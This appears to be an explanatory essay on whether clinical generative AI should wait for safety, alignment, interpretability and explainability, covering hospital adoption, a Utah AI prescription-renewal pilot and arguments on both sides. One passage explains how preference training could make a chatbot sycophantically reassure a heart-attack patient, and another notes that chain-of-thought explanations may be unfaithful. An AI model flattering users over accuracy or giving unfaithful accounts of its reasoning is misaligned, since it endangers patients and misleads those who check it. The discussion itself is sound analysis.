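# Should generative AI in medicine wait until it can be aligned, interpreted and explained?

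## What is being asked to wait, and for what

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Clinical generative AI means an LLM, or a similar text-producing system, used in patient care by clinicians or patients. Some clinicians, ethicists and researchers want to keep these systems out of routine care until researchers have made them safer, aligned them with the right values, learned to interpret their inner workings and got them to explain their answers. Others think successful clinical testing is enough, and still others would decide separately for each use.

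Developers usually train an LLM in three phases (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, *Generative AI in Medicine*, 2024). First, they train it on text scraped from the internet, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it estimates well how likely each possible word is to come next. They then train it on instructions paired with reasonable responses, such as a request to put a discharge report into lay terms. Last, people choose which of two responses they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Some developers also add medical material during training, such as research abstracts or physicians' answers.

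The software usually writes an answer by drawing the next word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after a patient describes chest pain, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to an opening word that leads towards "call an ambulance" and 0.03 to one that leads towards "rest at home". If a thousand patients sent the identical message, about thirty would get the second opening word, and the later words would tend to follow from it. Developers can turn the randomness down, but the probabilities still shift when a patient words the message differently or when the model is updated. Scott, Reddy and colleagues warn in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2025) that such updates may go unannounced.

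### From drafting notes to renewing prescriptions

Most clinical use of generative AI so far is for paperwork. In ambient documentation, software listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed UK general practitioners (GPs) and found that Heidi Health, an ambient documentation product, was their second most common generative tool, after ChatGPT.

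Generative AI also summarizes existing records. Some hospitals, for example, use it to condense a patient's chart when one nursing shift hands over to another. Errors in these summaries are harder to notice than errors in a draft note, because the doctor who held the consultation can check the note against memory, while the incoming nurse reads the summary to avoid reading the whole chart.

Other systems advise clinicians on what to do. OpenEvidence is a platform that answers medical questions for US health professionals. It had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of research published in October 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. A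 clinician's review offers less protection in those fields, because a cardiologist asking about a skin condition is less able to spot a wrong answer than a dermatologist.

Some systems advise patients directly, without a clinician involved. About a third of US hospitals offer a patient-facing chatbot, and many people consult general-purpose chatbots on their own.

The closest example to AI acting without review is in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The chatbot can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression if a licensed prescriber has already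 ordered them, but it cannot renew injectable drugs. In the first phase, physicians review all of its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

The programme was still in that phase around August 2026, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported early results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, the physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah's Office of AI Policy has begun an independent review.

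### How far hospitals and clinicians have gone

The best figures for hospitals come from a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed replies from 2,203 hospitals, weighted them to represent the country, and found that 77% used generative AI. The rate has probably risen since. They also broke the uses down by task:

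| Task | Share of US hospitals using AI for it, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Clinical decision support (generative or older predictive AI) | 54% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Writing patient-portal messages | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Patient-facing chatbots | 32% |
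| Summarising charts for a move to another care setting | 26% |

The growth is slightly less steep than it looks. Everson, Nong and Richwine reported a rate of 31.5% for 2024 in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), but they counted only tools built into the electronic health record. On that narrower measure the 2025 figure is 61%, so adoption roughly doubled in a year. A hospital also counts as a user if a single department has the tool, and the percentages don't show how many patients it affects.

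The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported that 72% of US physicians used at least one AI tool in practice in January and February 2026, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The survey's list of tools includes some that are not generative, such as risk prediction. The most common use was summarizing research and care standards, at 39%, and 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis.

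Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,004 UK GPs in January 2026 and found that 52% used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 25% a year earlier. Most of the users relied on ChatGPT. More than a quarter of the users sought help with differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and about as many asked about treatment options. The respondents were volunteers on an online platform for doctors, so they may be more willing than other GPs to try new software. Fewer figures are available from elsewhere, but *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* cites a survey in the German state of Saxony in which 45% of GPs reported using some form of AI.

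### Four questions about one bad answer

Suppose a 58-year-old man is having a heart attack and types into a chatbot that his chest has felt tight for an hour. The chatbot replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should stay at home and rest.

To assess safety, we need to know how often the chatbot tells people who describe a heart attack to go to bed, and how many of them die or suffer lasting damage. We also need to count the opposite error, since sending everyone with a sore chest to hospital does a different kind of harm. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) describes two common sources of such errors. One is hallucination, when a system produces plausible text that is false or misleading, such as a guideline on chest pain that does not exist. The other is brittleness, when a system fails on inputs unlike those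 it was trained on. The same chatbot might respond correctly to "crushing chest pain" but miss the heart attack of a patient who writes that his chest "feels funny". An investigator can measure how often both problems occur without knowing anything about how the network produces its text.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour follows the goals and values that people intend it to have, including in situations nobody tested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safety challenges of AI in medicine*, define it similarly, as adherence to human-defined objectives and principles, and treat it as a branch of safety alongside reliability. The debate about waiting is clearer if alignment and reliability are kept separate, because an alignment failure has a particular cause and ordinary tests can miss it. In the chest-pain case, training may have taught the model to reassure. If the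 people who compared answers in the last phase of training preferred the calming ones, the developers will have trained the model to give calming answers. The result would be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot would do worst with the man who adds that he is sure it's nothing, and a test made up of neutrally worded cases could miss the problem. A well-aligned chatbot may still give the fatal answer if its medical knowledge is wrong.

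Interpretability means understanding how a model computes its answer by examining its internal activity. Here a researcher would look inside the network to find out what produced the advice to stay at home. The model's activity might contain nothing corresponding to a heart attack, which would point to a gap in its medical knowledge, or it might contain something that did, with a later part of the computation steering the answer towards comforting the man, which would point back to alignment. The two faults need different repairs, even though they produce the same advice. Developers know a model's architecture and every one of its parameters without knowing why it answers as it does. Scott and colleagues write that nobody can understand the behaviour of models with billions of parameters. That is too strong if they mean that researchers can learn nothing from the inside, but it is fair as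 a description of what a hospital buying such a system can find out.

A system is explainable to the extent that it gives reasons that a user, and not only a researcher, can understand and check. The practical test is whether those reasons let anyone catch the mistake. If the chatbot adds that pain made worse by movement usually comes from a muscle, a nurse reading over the man's shoulder may notice that he never mentioned movement, though the man himself may not. Many current models also write out a chain of thought, reasoning steps that appear before or alongside the answer, which gives a reader more to check. But a model generates its explanation by the same word-by-word process as its answer, so the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation could still save the man's life if it contained a visible error, while a faithful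 one would not help him if only an engineer could follow it.

A system can satisfy one of these demands and fail the others. A large study might show that the chatbot almost never sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, without anyone understanding how it works. Testing a system this way, in the setting where it will be used and without needing to know how it works, is called clinical validation, and it directly measures only safety. Researchers might also trace the bad answer to its origin in the network and still be unable to fix it. So a person who wants medicine to wait for all four is asking for much more than a person who wants fewer missed heart attacks, even if the same missed heart attack worries them both.

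### What "wait" can mean

Waiting could mean not using generative AI at all, in research or in care. Few people are likely to want this, because it would also end the studies with real patients that might show a system is safe.

A second meaning of "wait" is to use generative AI only in research. Investigators could run supervised studies, or silent trials in which a system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Routine use in patient care would have to wait. This is the most natural reading of the proposed threshold, but generative AI is already so widely used that it would mean withdrawing systems more than delaying them. Nearly three quarters of US hospitals would have to switch off their note-drafting software or enrol its users in a study.

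The third meaning, no use without clinician review, would disrupt much less. AI could still draft notes and messages if a clinician read them before they took effect, and OpenEvidence could continue because its users are clinicians. Patient-facing chatbots that give medical advice would have to stop unless staff checked each reply. The Doctronic programme in Utah would be allowed in its first phase, when a doctor checks every case, but not in its second, when Doctronic will check a 10% sample, according to Fierce Healthcare.

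Critics of that programme have asked for different things. Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to state officials in the spring to call for a halt. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight, which is close to the third meaning. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts told Perrone that they did not oppose AI prescribing, but that an AI system should first meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. These experts are asking for testing, which a system could pass even if nobody had interpreted its inner workings.

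How much the third meaning protects patients depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, and this may well get worse as the machine improves. Shanmugam and colleagues noted in 2024 that clinicians still had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients heavily. Doctors have to read a draft to rewrite it, but after approving two hundred good drafts in a row they have less reason to read the next one closely.

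## The case for waiting

Nurses, medical associations, bioethicists and computer scientists have all called for some kind of delay. Most of them make only part of the argument, and few would accept all of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Tests show how a system performs on the cases in the tests, and real patients keep turning up with others.
2. A general-purpose "black box" can fail on those patients in ways that no tester anticipated.
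3. One model serves millions of people, so a single fault repeats wherever they use it.
4. Clinicians cannot answer for reasoning they cannot inspect, and patients cannot consent to it.
5. Adoption is hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that routine use should wait for advances in all four areas: safety, alignment, interpretability and explainability.

### The patients whom tests leave out

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, describe in detail what current tests miss. They object to one use, autonomous triage, in which a system decides with little or no involvement from a clinician how urgently a new patient needs care. In their example, a 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase, peaked within seconds and was the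 worst of her life, which together suggest bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask about any of this, suggests a tension headache or migraine, and recommends routine follow-up.

A doctor who knew little about a patient's headache would ask more questions and order a scan more readily, because missing a bleed is far worse than scanning a healthy person. Sivanathan and colleagues write that LLMs often do neither. They cite a 2026 simulation by Auger and Scott, which tested frontier models (Sivanathan and colleagues do not name them) on 1,000 headache consultations. In 5.2% of cases with a full history, the models recognized that they could not yet decide. With only a fifth of the information, they did so in just 13.8% of cases.

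Published studies often exclude the patients who would expose this weakness. Before the diagnostic chatbot AMIE took histories from 100 urgent-care patients, clinic staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care. In a study of an autonomous telemedicine system, the headline 96.3% agreement with clinicians covered only the cases in which the system passed a confidence threshold. Screening out emergencies is sensible in an early study, but the results then provide little evidence of how a system would handle them.

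Sivanathan and colleagues want harder tests. Evaluators would hide parts of a simulated patient's history and penalize both missed emergencies and needless referrals, but missed emergencies more heavily. Evaluators would also have to show that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. The tests would score what a system does and ignore its account of its own reasoning, which Sivanathan and colleagues consider unreliable. They write that "none of this requires waiting for a new architecture," and it doesn't require waiting for interpretability either.

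Sivanathan and colleagues blame the problem partly on training, because learning to predict text or please human raters does not teach a model that a missed bleed is worse than an unnecessary scan. That would be an alignment fault, but one of the studies they cite suggests that developers can already reduce it. In Breda and colleagues' 2026 randomized study of 13,917 people, AI agents that worked through a structured symptom interview before offering a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead. Sivanathan and colleagues reasonably reply that accuracy on everyday illness does not establish safety in rare emergencies.

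Eight of the thirteen authors list a company, Atman Labs, as an affiliation. They declare no conflict of interest and do not describe the company's business.

### Failures nobody thought to test for

Evaluators can test for failures they have thought of, for example by hiding part of a headache patient's history. Unforeseen failures are harder to guard against, and general-purpose models can fail in more ways than narrow ones. A program that grades photographs of the retina takes one kind of input and returns one of a few grades, while an LLM accepts any text and can write almost anything in reply. Bonnie Castillo, speaking for the union National Nurses United at a US Senate forum, argued that health care consists of "non-routine situations". If so, LLMs would routinely be used in situations that testing had not covered.

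In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that AI needs more oversight than other medical interventions, partly because it can rely on spurious correlations and become less reliable when its input data change. For example, a model might learn to rate patients as sicker when their notes contain abbreviations that intensive-care doctors use. It would do well in tests at the same hospital, where those abbreviations usually do indicate sicker patients. But at a hospital where all doctors use them, it would rate every patient as critically ill. A researcher who could see what the model relied on might catch the fault before it affected a patient.

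Cinà and colleagues therefore want explanation techniques as well as clinical trials. Developers could use these techniques to discard an implausible model before spending years testing it. But Cinà and colleagues mostly give examples of predictive models, where a doctor can see that the software gave weight to a patient's glucose level and judge whether that makes sense. Finding an equally clear reason behind a paragraph of generated advice is much harder.

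The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a stricter line in 2019, urging developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to build models that people can read directly. She had already helped build one, a 2015 stroke-prediction model that, according to Cinà and colleagues, matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to interpret as the scoring systems doctors were used to. But that model is a short list of rules, and it cannot summarize a chart or hold a conversation. Following Rudin's advice would therefore mean keeping LLMs out of high-stakes decisions until someone builds one that people can read in the same way.

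The strongest reason to wait for interpretability is that a model may fail in ways nobody anticipated. If tests could find every dangerous fault, looking inside the model would add little to patients' safety. But no evidence can rule out a failure that nobody has imagined, whether in an LLM or a new drug. This reason therefore supports a special rule for AI only if AI fails less predictably than the treatments doctors already use. Cinà and colleagues think it does, but they don't make explanation a strict requirement, because explanation techniques may not be mature enough.

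### One fault, millions of patients

Rare faults matter more when many people use a model. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice to one patient in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 patients would have about a 90% chance of missing the error, yet if ten million people used the model, about a thousand of them would get dangerous advice. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, investigators would need to test the model on about 30,000 patients without such an error, and the result would hold only for patients like the ones they studied.

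Doctors make dangerous mistakes too, and may well make them more often than generative AI does. But different doctors miss different things, so a second opinion can catch the first doctor's error. If both doctors consult the same model, the second opinion may repeat the error.

This is a good reason to demand larger studies, to release a system gradually and to keep monitoring it. It is a weaker reason to wait for interpretability, because the uniformity also lets the developer correct a known fault for every user at once. The correction may introduce a new fault, which would spread just as widely.

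### Who answers for the advice

The American Medical Association gave a different reason when it adopted a policy on explainable AI in June 2025. According to the report behind the policy, an unexplainable system takes the clinician's training and expertise out of the decision, because doctors receive a conclusion that they may feel compelled to act on without being able to judge whether it is right. Nicolas Oliver of Indiana University's Center for Bioethics argued in 2025 that patients trust doctors partly because doctors face consequences when they fall below the required standard, and that nobody has settled who should face them when an AI system fails. Oliver would still allow AI under human oversight. National Nurses United warns on its page *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* that a nurse could lose a licence over a model's mistake while the hospital and the software company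 refuse to accept responsibility.

Good trial results would not answer this objection, because doctors can fairly resent being blamed for advice they could not check, even if it is usually right. But they can often check advice without seeing the reasoning behind it. A doctor can compare a suggested antibiotic dose with a guideline in a minute. A prediction that a patient will deteriorate overnight is harder to check, because no reference book can confirm it. Even then, legislators could make the developer liable for mistakes without anyone having to explain them.

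The argument from consent is weaker. The AMA holds that a company's intellectual property should not override a patient's right to transparency and autonomy. Yet patients normally consent to a drug after hearing about its benefits, risks and alternatives, and few ask how it works in the body. By the same standard, they would need to know that AI was used in their care and how often it goes wrong. Doctors with good data could tell them both without any advance in interpretability.

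### Whether medicine could go back

The case for waiting is much stronger if hospitals can't easily withdraw a system that turns out to be harmful, because they then can't rely on trying it, watching the results and stopping when something goes wrong.

Cinà and colleagues fear a loss of control that, in their view, rigorous clinical validation alone cannot prevent. They worry that clinicians who cannot engage with a system's reasons may end up merely carrying out whatever studies have shown to work, and that automation erodes skill. A trial could easily miss this problem because its doctors would have trained without the system and might catch errors that doctors trained with it would not.

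There is some evidence that software already overrides staff. National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 members in early 2024. In facilities that used software to score a patient's likely outcome or risk of complications, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. However, the union was campaigning against AI, and these scores mostly come from older predictive software. Letting nurses change the scores would also be an easier remedy than interpretability, because nobody would need to understand how the software produced them. National Nurses United (2026) has promoted a similar measure, California's AB 2575, which would have barred employers from using AI to replace health workers' professional judgement. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) lists the bill as vetoed.

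Six months after ChatGPT's release, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2023) warned that rushing to adopt untested systems could harm patients and erode trust in AI, and so delay its benefits.

US hospitals took up generative AI very quickly, but none of this shows that they would be unable to stop using it. Because most of them already use it, the warning now applies best to uses that have barely begun, such as prescribing without review. For established uses, it is a better argument for making sure staff can still work without the software than for waiting.

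### How far each version goes

National Nurses United has gone furthest. In May 2024 its president called for "an immediate pause" on introducing AI into health care settings. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reported that the union also wanted hospitals to stop using any tool not proven safe and equitable. Michelle Mahon, a union official, rejected any middle ground because it would mean deciding how many deaths are acceptable. But patients can also die because they lack a tool that works, so a pause does not avoid that choice. The American Nurses Association (2026) has asked for guardrails instead. Pennic (2026), in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, reports that the association wants nurses to remain the final accountable decision-makers.

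In a 2023 statement specifically on LLMs, WHO asked for clear evidence of benefit before their widespread use in routine care, including use by individuals. It listed explainability among its six guiding principles but did not make it a condition for widespread use. In January 2024, WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* asked governments to set standards and pass laws.

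Later in 2024 Jay Anders, chief medical officer of Medicomp Systems, argued in Chief Healthcare Executive that the industry should "slow the roll" on clinical AI while developers gathered better data, ran more validation studies and disclosed more about their products. Anders relied on a study of AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, and wrote that nearly half had not been trained on real patient data. But the study's lead author, whom Anders quotes, was describing how the devices had been evaluated, not how they had been trained. The study also covered AI devices in general rather than LLMs.

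Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, say that developers must solve the problem of explanation before widespread clinical deployment. Their timetable is gradual, starting with paperwork, which needs only basic traceability. Patient education follows, with explanations suited to the reader. Decision support under a clinician's oversight needs a stepwise rationale checked against guidelines, and autonomous triage needs "full transparency" and regulatory approval. A model could meet the requirement for decision support by citing the right guideline, even if nobody understood how it had reached its answer.

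The AMA's 2025 policy is stricter as written. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that clinical AI tools should normally be explainable, with exceptions "rare and justified". A qualified human must be able to understand and act on the tool's explanation of how it reached its output, and an independent body, not the developer, must decide whether the tool counts as explainable. Explainable tools still need safety and efficacy data. Many LLMs would probably fail a strict version of the explainability test, because the explanations they write may not reflect how they reached their outputs. Most US physicians now use some kind of AI, so the exceptions may already be common.

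The AMA's more recent demands are easier to meet. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates asked for enough information to support sound decisions, which for some tools may mean the sources and grade of the medical evidence. For autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, they want auditable safety data and want the treating physician to direct how the tools are used. The AMA represents physicians, who have a professional as well as a clinical interest in keeping that control.

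| Who | What should wait | Until |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United, 2024 | All AI in health care that is still unproven | Developers show that it is safe and equitable |
| WHO, 2023 | Widespread routine use of LLMs | There is clear evidence of benefit, and the risks have been addressed |
| Anders, 2024 | Rapid deployment of clinical AI | Data, validation and transparency improve |
| Mesinovic and colleagues, 2025 | Widespread clinical use of LLMs, in phases | Explanations are good enough for the risk |
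| AMA, 2025 | Unexplainable clinical tools, with rare exceptions | An independent body accepts the explanation, and there are safety and efficacy data |
| Sivanathan and colleagues, 2026 | Triage without a clinician | Systems pass tests with incomplete histories |

Nobody in the table asks for all four advances. Most want proof of safety and some also want explanations, but nobody requires that the model be aligned or that researchers understand its internal activity before it is used.

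### What the argument still needs

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if aligning, interpreting and explaining models would prevent the failures that tests miss, and if no easier safeguard would prevent them. Clinician review, gradual release, monitoring and tight limits on what a model may do all address some of the same dangers.

Those safeguards are weakest when nobody reviews the output and the harm is severe and slow to come to light. When the triage tool sends away the woman with the headache, no doctor sees the exchange, and the company may never learn that she had a bleed. But a doctor who reads a draft note straight after the consultation can correct it before it does harm. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for autonomous triage than for paperwork.

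Even for autonomous triage, people who want to wait need to say what would end the wait. Once evaluators had agreed on a pass mark, a developer could run the tests that Sivanathan and colleagues describe and find out whether a system had passed. "Full transparency" is harder to define. Mesinovic and colleagues suggest ways to assess explanations, such as asking clinicians how clear and faithful they are, but do not say how to tell when a model with billions of parameters is transparent enough.

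## The case against making these advances a condition

Opponents of the threshold think medicine already has a better one. Doctors may prescribe a drug once trials show that it works and is acceptably safe, even if nobody knows how it works, and AI systems could be held to the same standard. Holm (2023) calls this position the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Most of its defenders had in mind software that classifies images or predicts risks, so their arguments need checking before anyone applies them to LLMs.

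### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for pain for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. The philosopher Alex John London used aspirin as an example in an influential 2019 essay on the debate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, but it names London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first.

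London argues that medicine is less like engineering than people suppose. Engineers can calculate why a bridge will hold, but doctors often know that a treatment helps without knowing why. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Requiring AI to be explainable would hold it to a stricter standard than the drugs hospitals already use.

London also argues that a plausible explanation can do harm by leading doctors to the wrong treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. It took a series of trials to show that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at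 a higher rate than those who did not, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is harder to reconcile with London's argument. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them, so asthma looked protective in the records. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home might have discharged people in great danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the problem, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

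London rightly replies that the network was correct about who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested. But the network would have passed a test on past records, because patients with asthma had survived more often. A trial that used its scores to guide care could have exposed the danger, but only by putting some patients at risk. Reading the model, as Cinà and colleagues recommend, could reveal such a fault without that risk.

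London wants developers and hospitals to verify a system's accuracy. Developers would have to name the tasks for which they had validated the system, much as a drug's label lists its approved uses, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would then keep auditing it.

### Why after-the-fact explanations may add little

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticize explanations of black-box models, though they do not object to models simple enough to read. The explanations they criticize are produced afterwards, usually by a second, simpler model trained to imitate the black box.

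Suppose a black box reads a scan and reports a high risk of cancer, and a simpler model used to explain the result indicates that the size of a shadow mattered most. The simpler model did not make the prediction, and it cannot match the black box perfectly, because then the hospital could use it instead. A doctor who reads the explanation may therefore have what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false sense of knowing how the system works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that people investigating an error could blame something that played no part in it.

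Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. This was stricter than the standard in force, because the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices as equivalent to products already on sale, usually without a trial. They make an exception for software that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, where fairness may require rules that people can inspect in advance, even if that makes the software somewhat less accurate.

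Holm answers that a simplified account can still explain something. The ideal gas law helps people understand real gases even though it leaves out a great deal about them. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, would combine rigorous trials with partial explanations, but accepts that low-stakes uses may not need the explanations. These replies show that explanations might be worth having, but not that a system that does well in trials should stay out of use until it has them.

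LLMs write their own explanations, so the point about imperfect imitation doesn't carry over directly, but the worry about unfaithful explanations does.

### Who owes the patient a reason

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that explanation matters for political legitimacy as well as safety, because people are entitled to reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. An individual doctor's thinking may be as obscure as a neural network's, but appeals, reviews and court proceedings can draw out reasons that others can contest. Maclure sees nothing comparable for opaque AI.

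In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva replies that such institutions already justify the use of opaque drugs. Researchers run trials, regulators review the results, health services decide what to fund, and professional bodies write guidelines. Together they can tell a patient why using a treatment is reasonable without telling her how it works. Da Silva imagines an AI tool that performs well in diverse populations and leads to better long-term health than the average clinician's advice, although an analysis suggests that it relies on strange inputs. Da Silva would investigate the inputs but leave the tool on the market.

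Da Silva states most of the defence's limits. It covers "at least lower risk" tools that have passed rigorous testing. Da Silva also wants stronger evidence before sale for tools that keep learning, and acknowledges that products sold directly to consumers may escape some stages of review. An autonomous triage chatbot could fall outside the defence because missing a bleed in the brain is not a low risk, and because a consumer product may reach patients without passing every stage of review.

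Holm has a different objection, about decisions that doctors and patients make together. Suppose a validated system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right and list the side effects, but can't explain why this operation ranks above a smaller one. She may care more about avoiding major surgery than about a small gain in survival, while the ranking may be based on the opposite priority. Developers could avoid much of the problem by having the system estimate the results of each option and letting the patient rank them. The estimates would still need validation, but she could weigh them without knowing how the system produced them.

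### Compared with what?

Patients still need care while they wait for better AI, and that care includes errors. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, opposes most uses of opaque AI but cites a US estimate that 5% of adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error, and that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. If a model would make fewer harmful mistakes than the care it replaced, delaying it would lead to avoidable deaths, though how many depends on the use and the length of the delay. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" for this reason.

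Existing care also involves many judgements that nobody can fully explain. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of intensive care admissions, which may rest partly on a doctor's intuition or unconscious bias. Some equipment is opaque too. An anaesthetist interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* (2024) described monitors that use patented algorithms to reduce brain activity to a single number, although a skilled doctor can interpret the raw recording.

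However, the argument needs to compare a medical chatbot with what patients would realistically use instead. A patient who can't use one might see a specialist the same day, wait three weeks for a GP or rely on a search engine, and a chatbot that is worse than the specialist may be better than the search engine. The comparison also has to use evidence from real care. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, describe a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts that appeared to have an advantage over doctors in a study of past cases but was less accurate than senior consultants in a later randomized trial.

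A lower error rate may not be enough if the errors are of a different kind. *Lost in digitalization* (Stier, 2026) mentions image software that mistook a dragonfly for a manhole cover. Doctors and nurses know which mistakes tired colleagues tend to make and have built checks to catch them, but they may have no check for a mistake that no colleague would make. A fair trial therefore has to measure the harm errors do as well as their number.

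### The Swedish screening trial

A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows how medical AI can be accepted on the basis of outcomes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

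Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. False alarms were equally common, with 98.5% of women without cancer getting a negative result in both groups. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round. The software would pass if the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. Chance could explain that difference, but the 95% confidence interval excluded any rise above 18%, so the software passed. An earlier analysis of the same trial, which Gerdes cites, found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

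Gommers and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may consider adopting AI. They based this conclusion on what happened to the women screened and did not need to establish how the software judged each image.

Transpara is a non-generative system that examines one kind of image for one disease. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. The trial is strong evidence that a medical AI system can earn acceptance without anyone fully understanding it, but it is not evidence that any LLM is safe.

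Some writers already apply this reasoning to generative AI. *The Guessing Machine*, an essay on medical responsibility, compares the diagnostic chatbot AMIE with psychiatric drugs that doctors accept because they work, although nobody fully understands how. The comparison has several weaknesses.

### A drug stays the same

An aspirin tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as one made today. Stier argues that this is why doctors can rely on a drug they don't understand, and that AI may not offer the same stability. Some systems are locked, meaning they don't change after regulators approve them. Adaptive systems keep changing as new data arrive, and Stier expects future decision-support systems to be adaptive. Even a locked system's advice may change if it searches outside sources and those sources change.

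An LLM can stay fixed while people use it, but its developer may replace it at any time. Hospitals could insist on a fixed version and new tests before each update, but trials can take years. The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, finishing a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Few developers would leave an LLM unchanged for that long, and a hospital that made them do so would miss their corrections. Testers would probably rerun a standard set of cases after each update and save full trials for major changes. This is workable, but it would give doctors weaker evidence than they have for aspirin.

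The conditions around a frozen model can also change. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a hypothetical program that learned to recognize COVID-19 from symptoms such as a lost sense of smell, and could get worse as the virus mutated and the symptoms changed. Blackman and Veerapen quote a real example. Software for detecting diabetic eye disease beat expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. They reply, convincingly, that openness about how developers built and tested a system would do more to reveal such limits than an explanation of each output. Testing the system where it will be used would help too.

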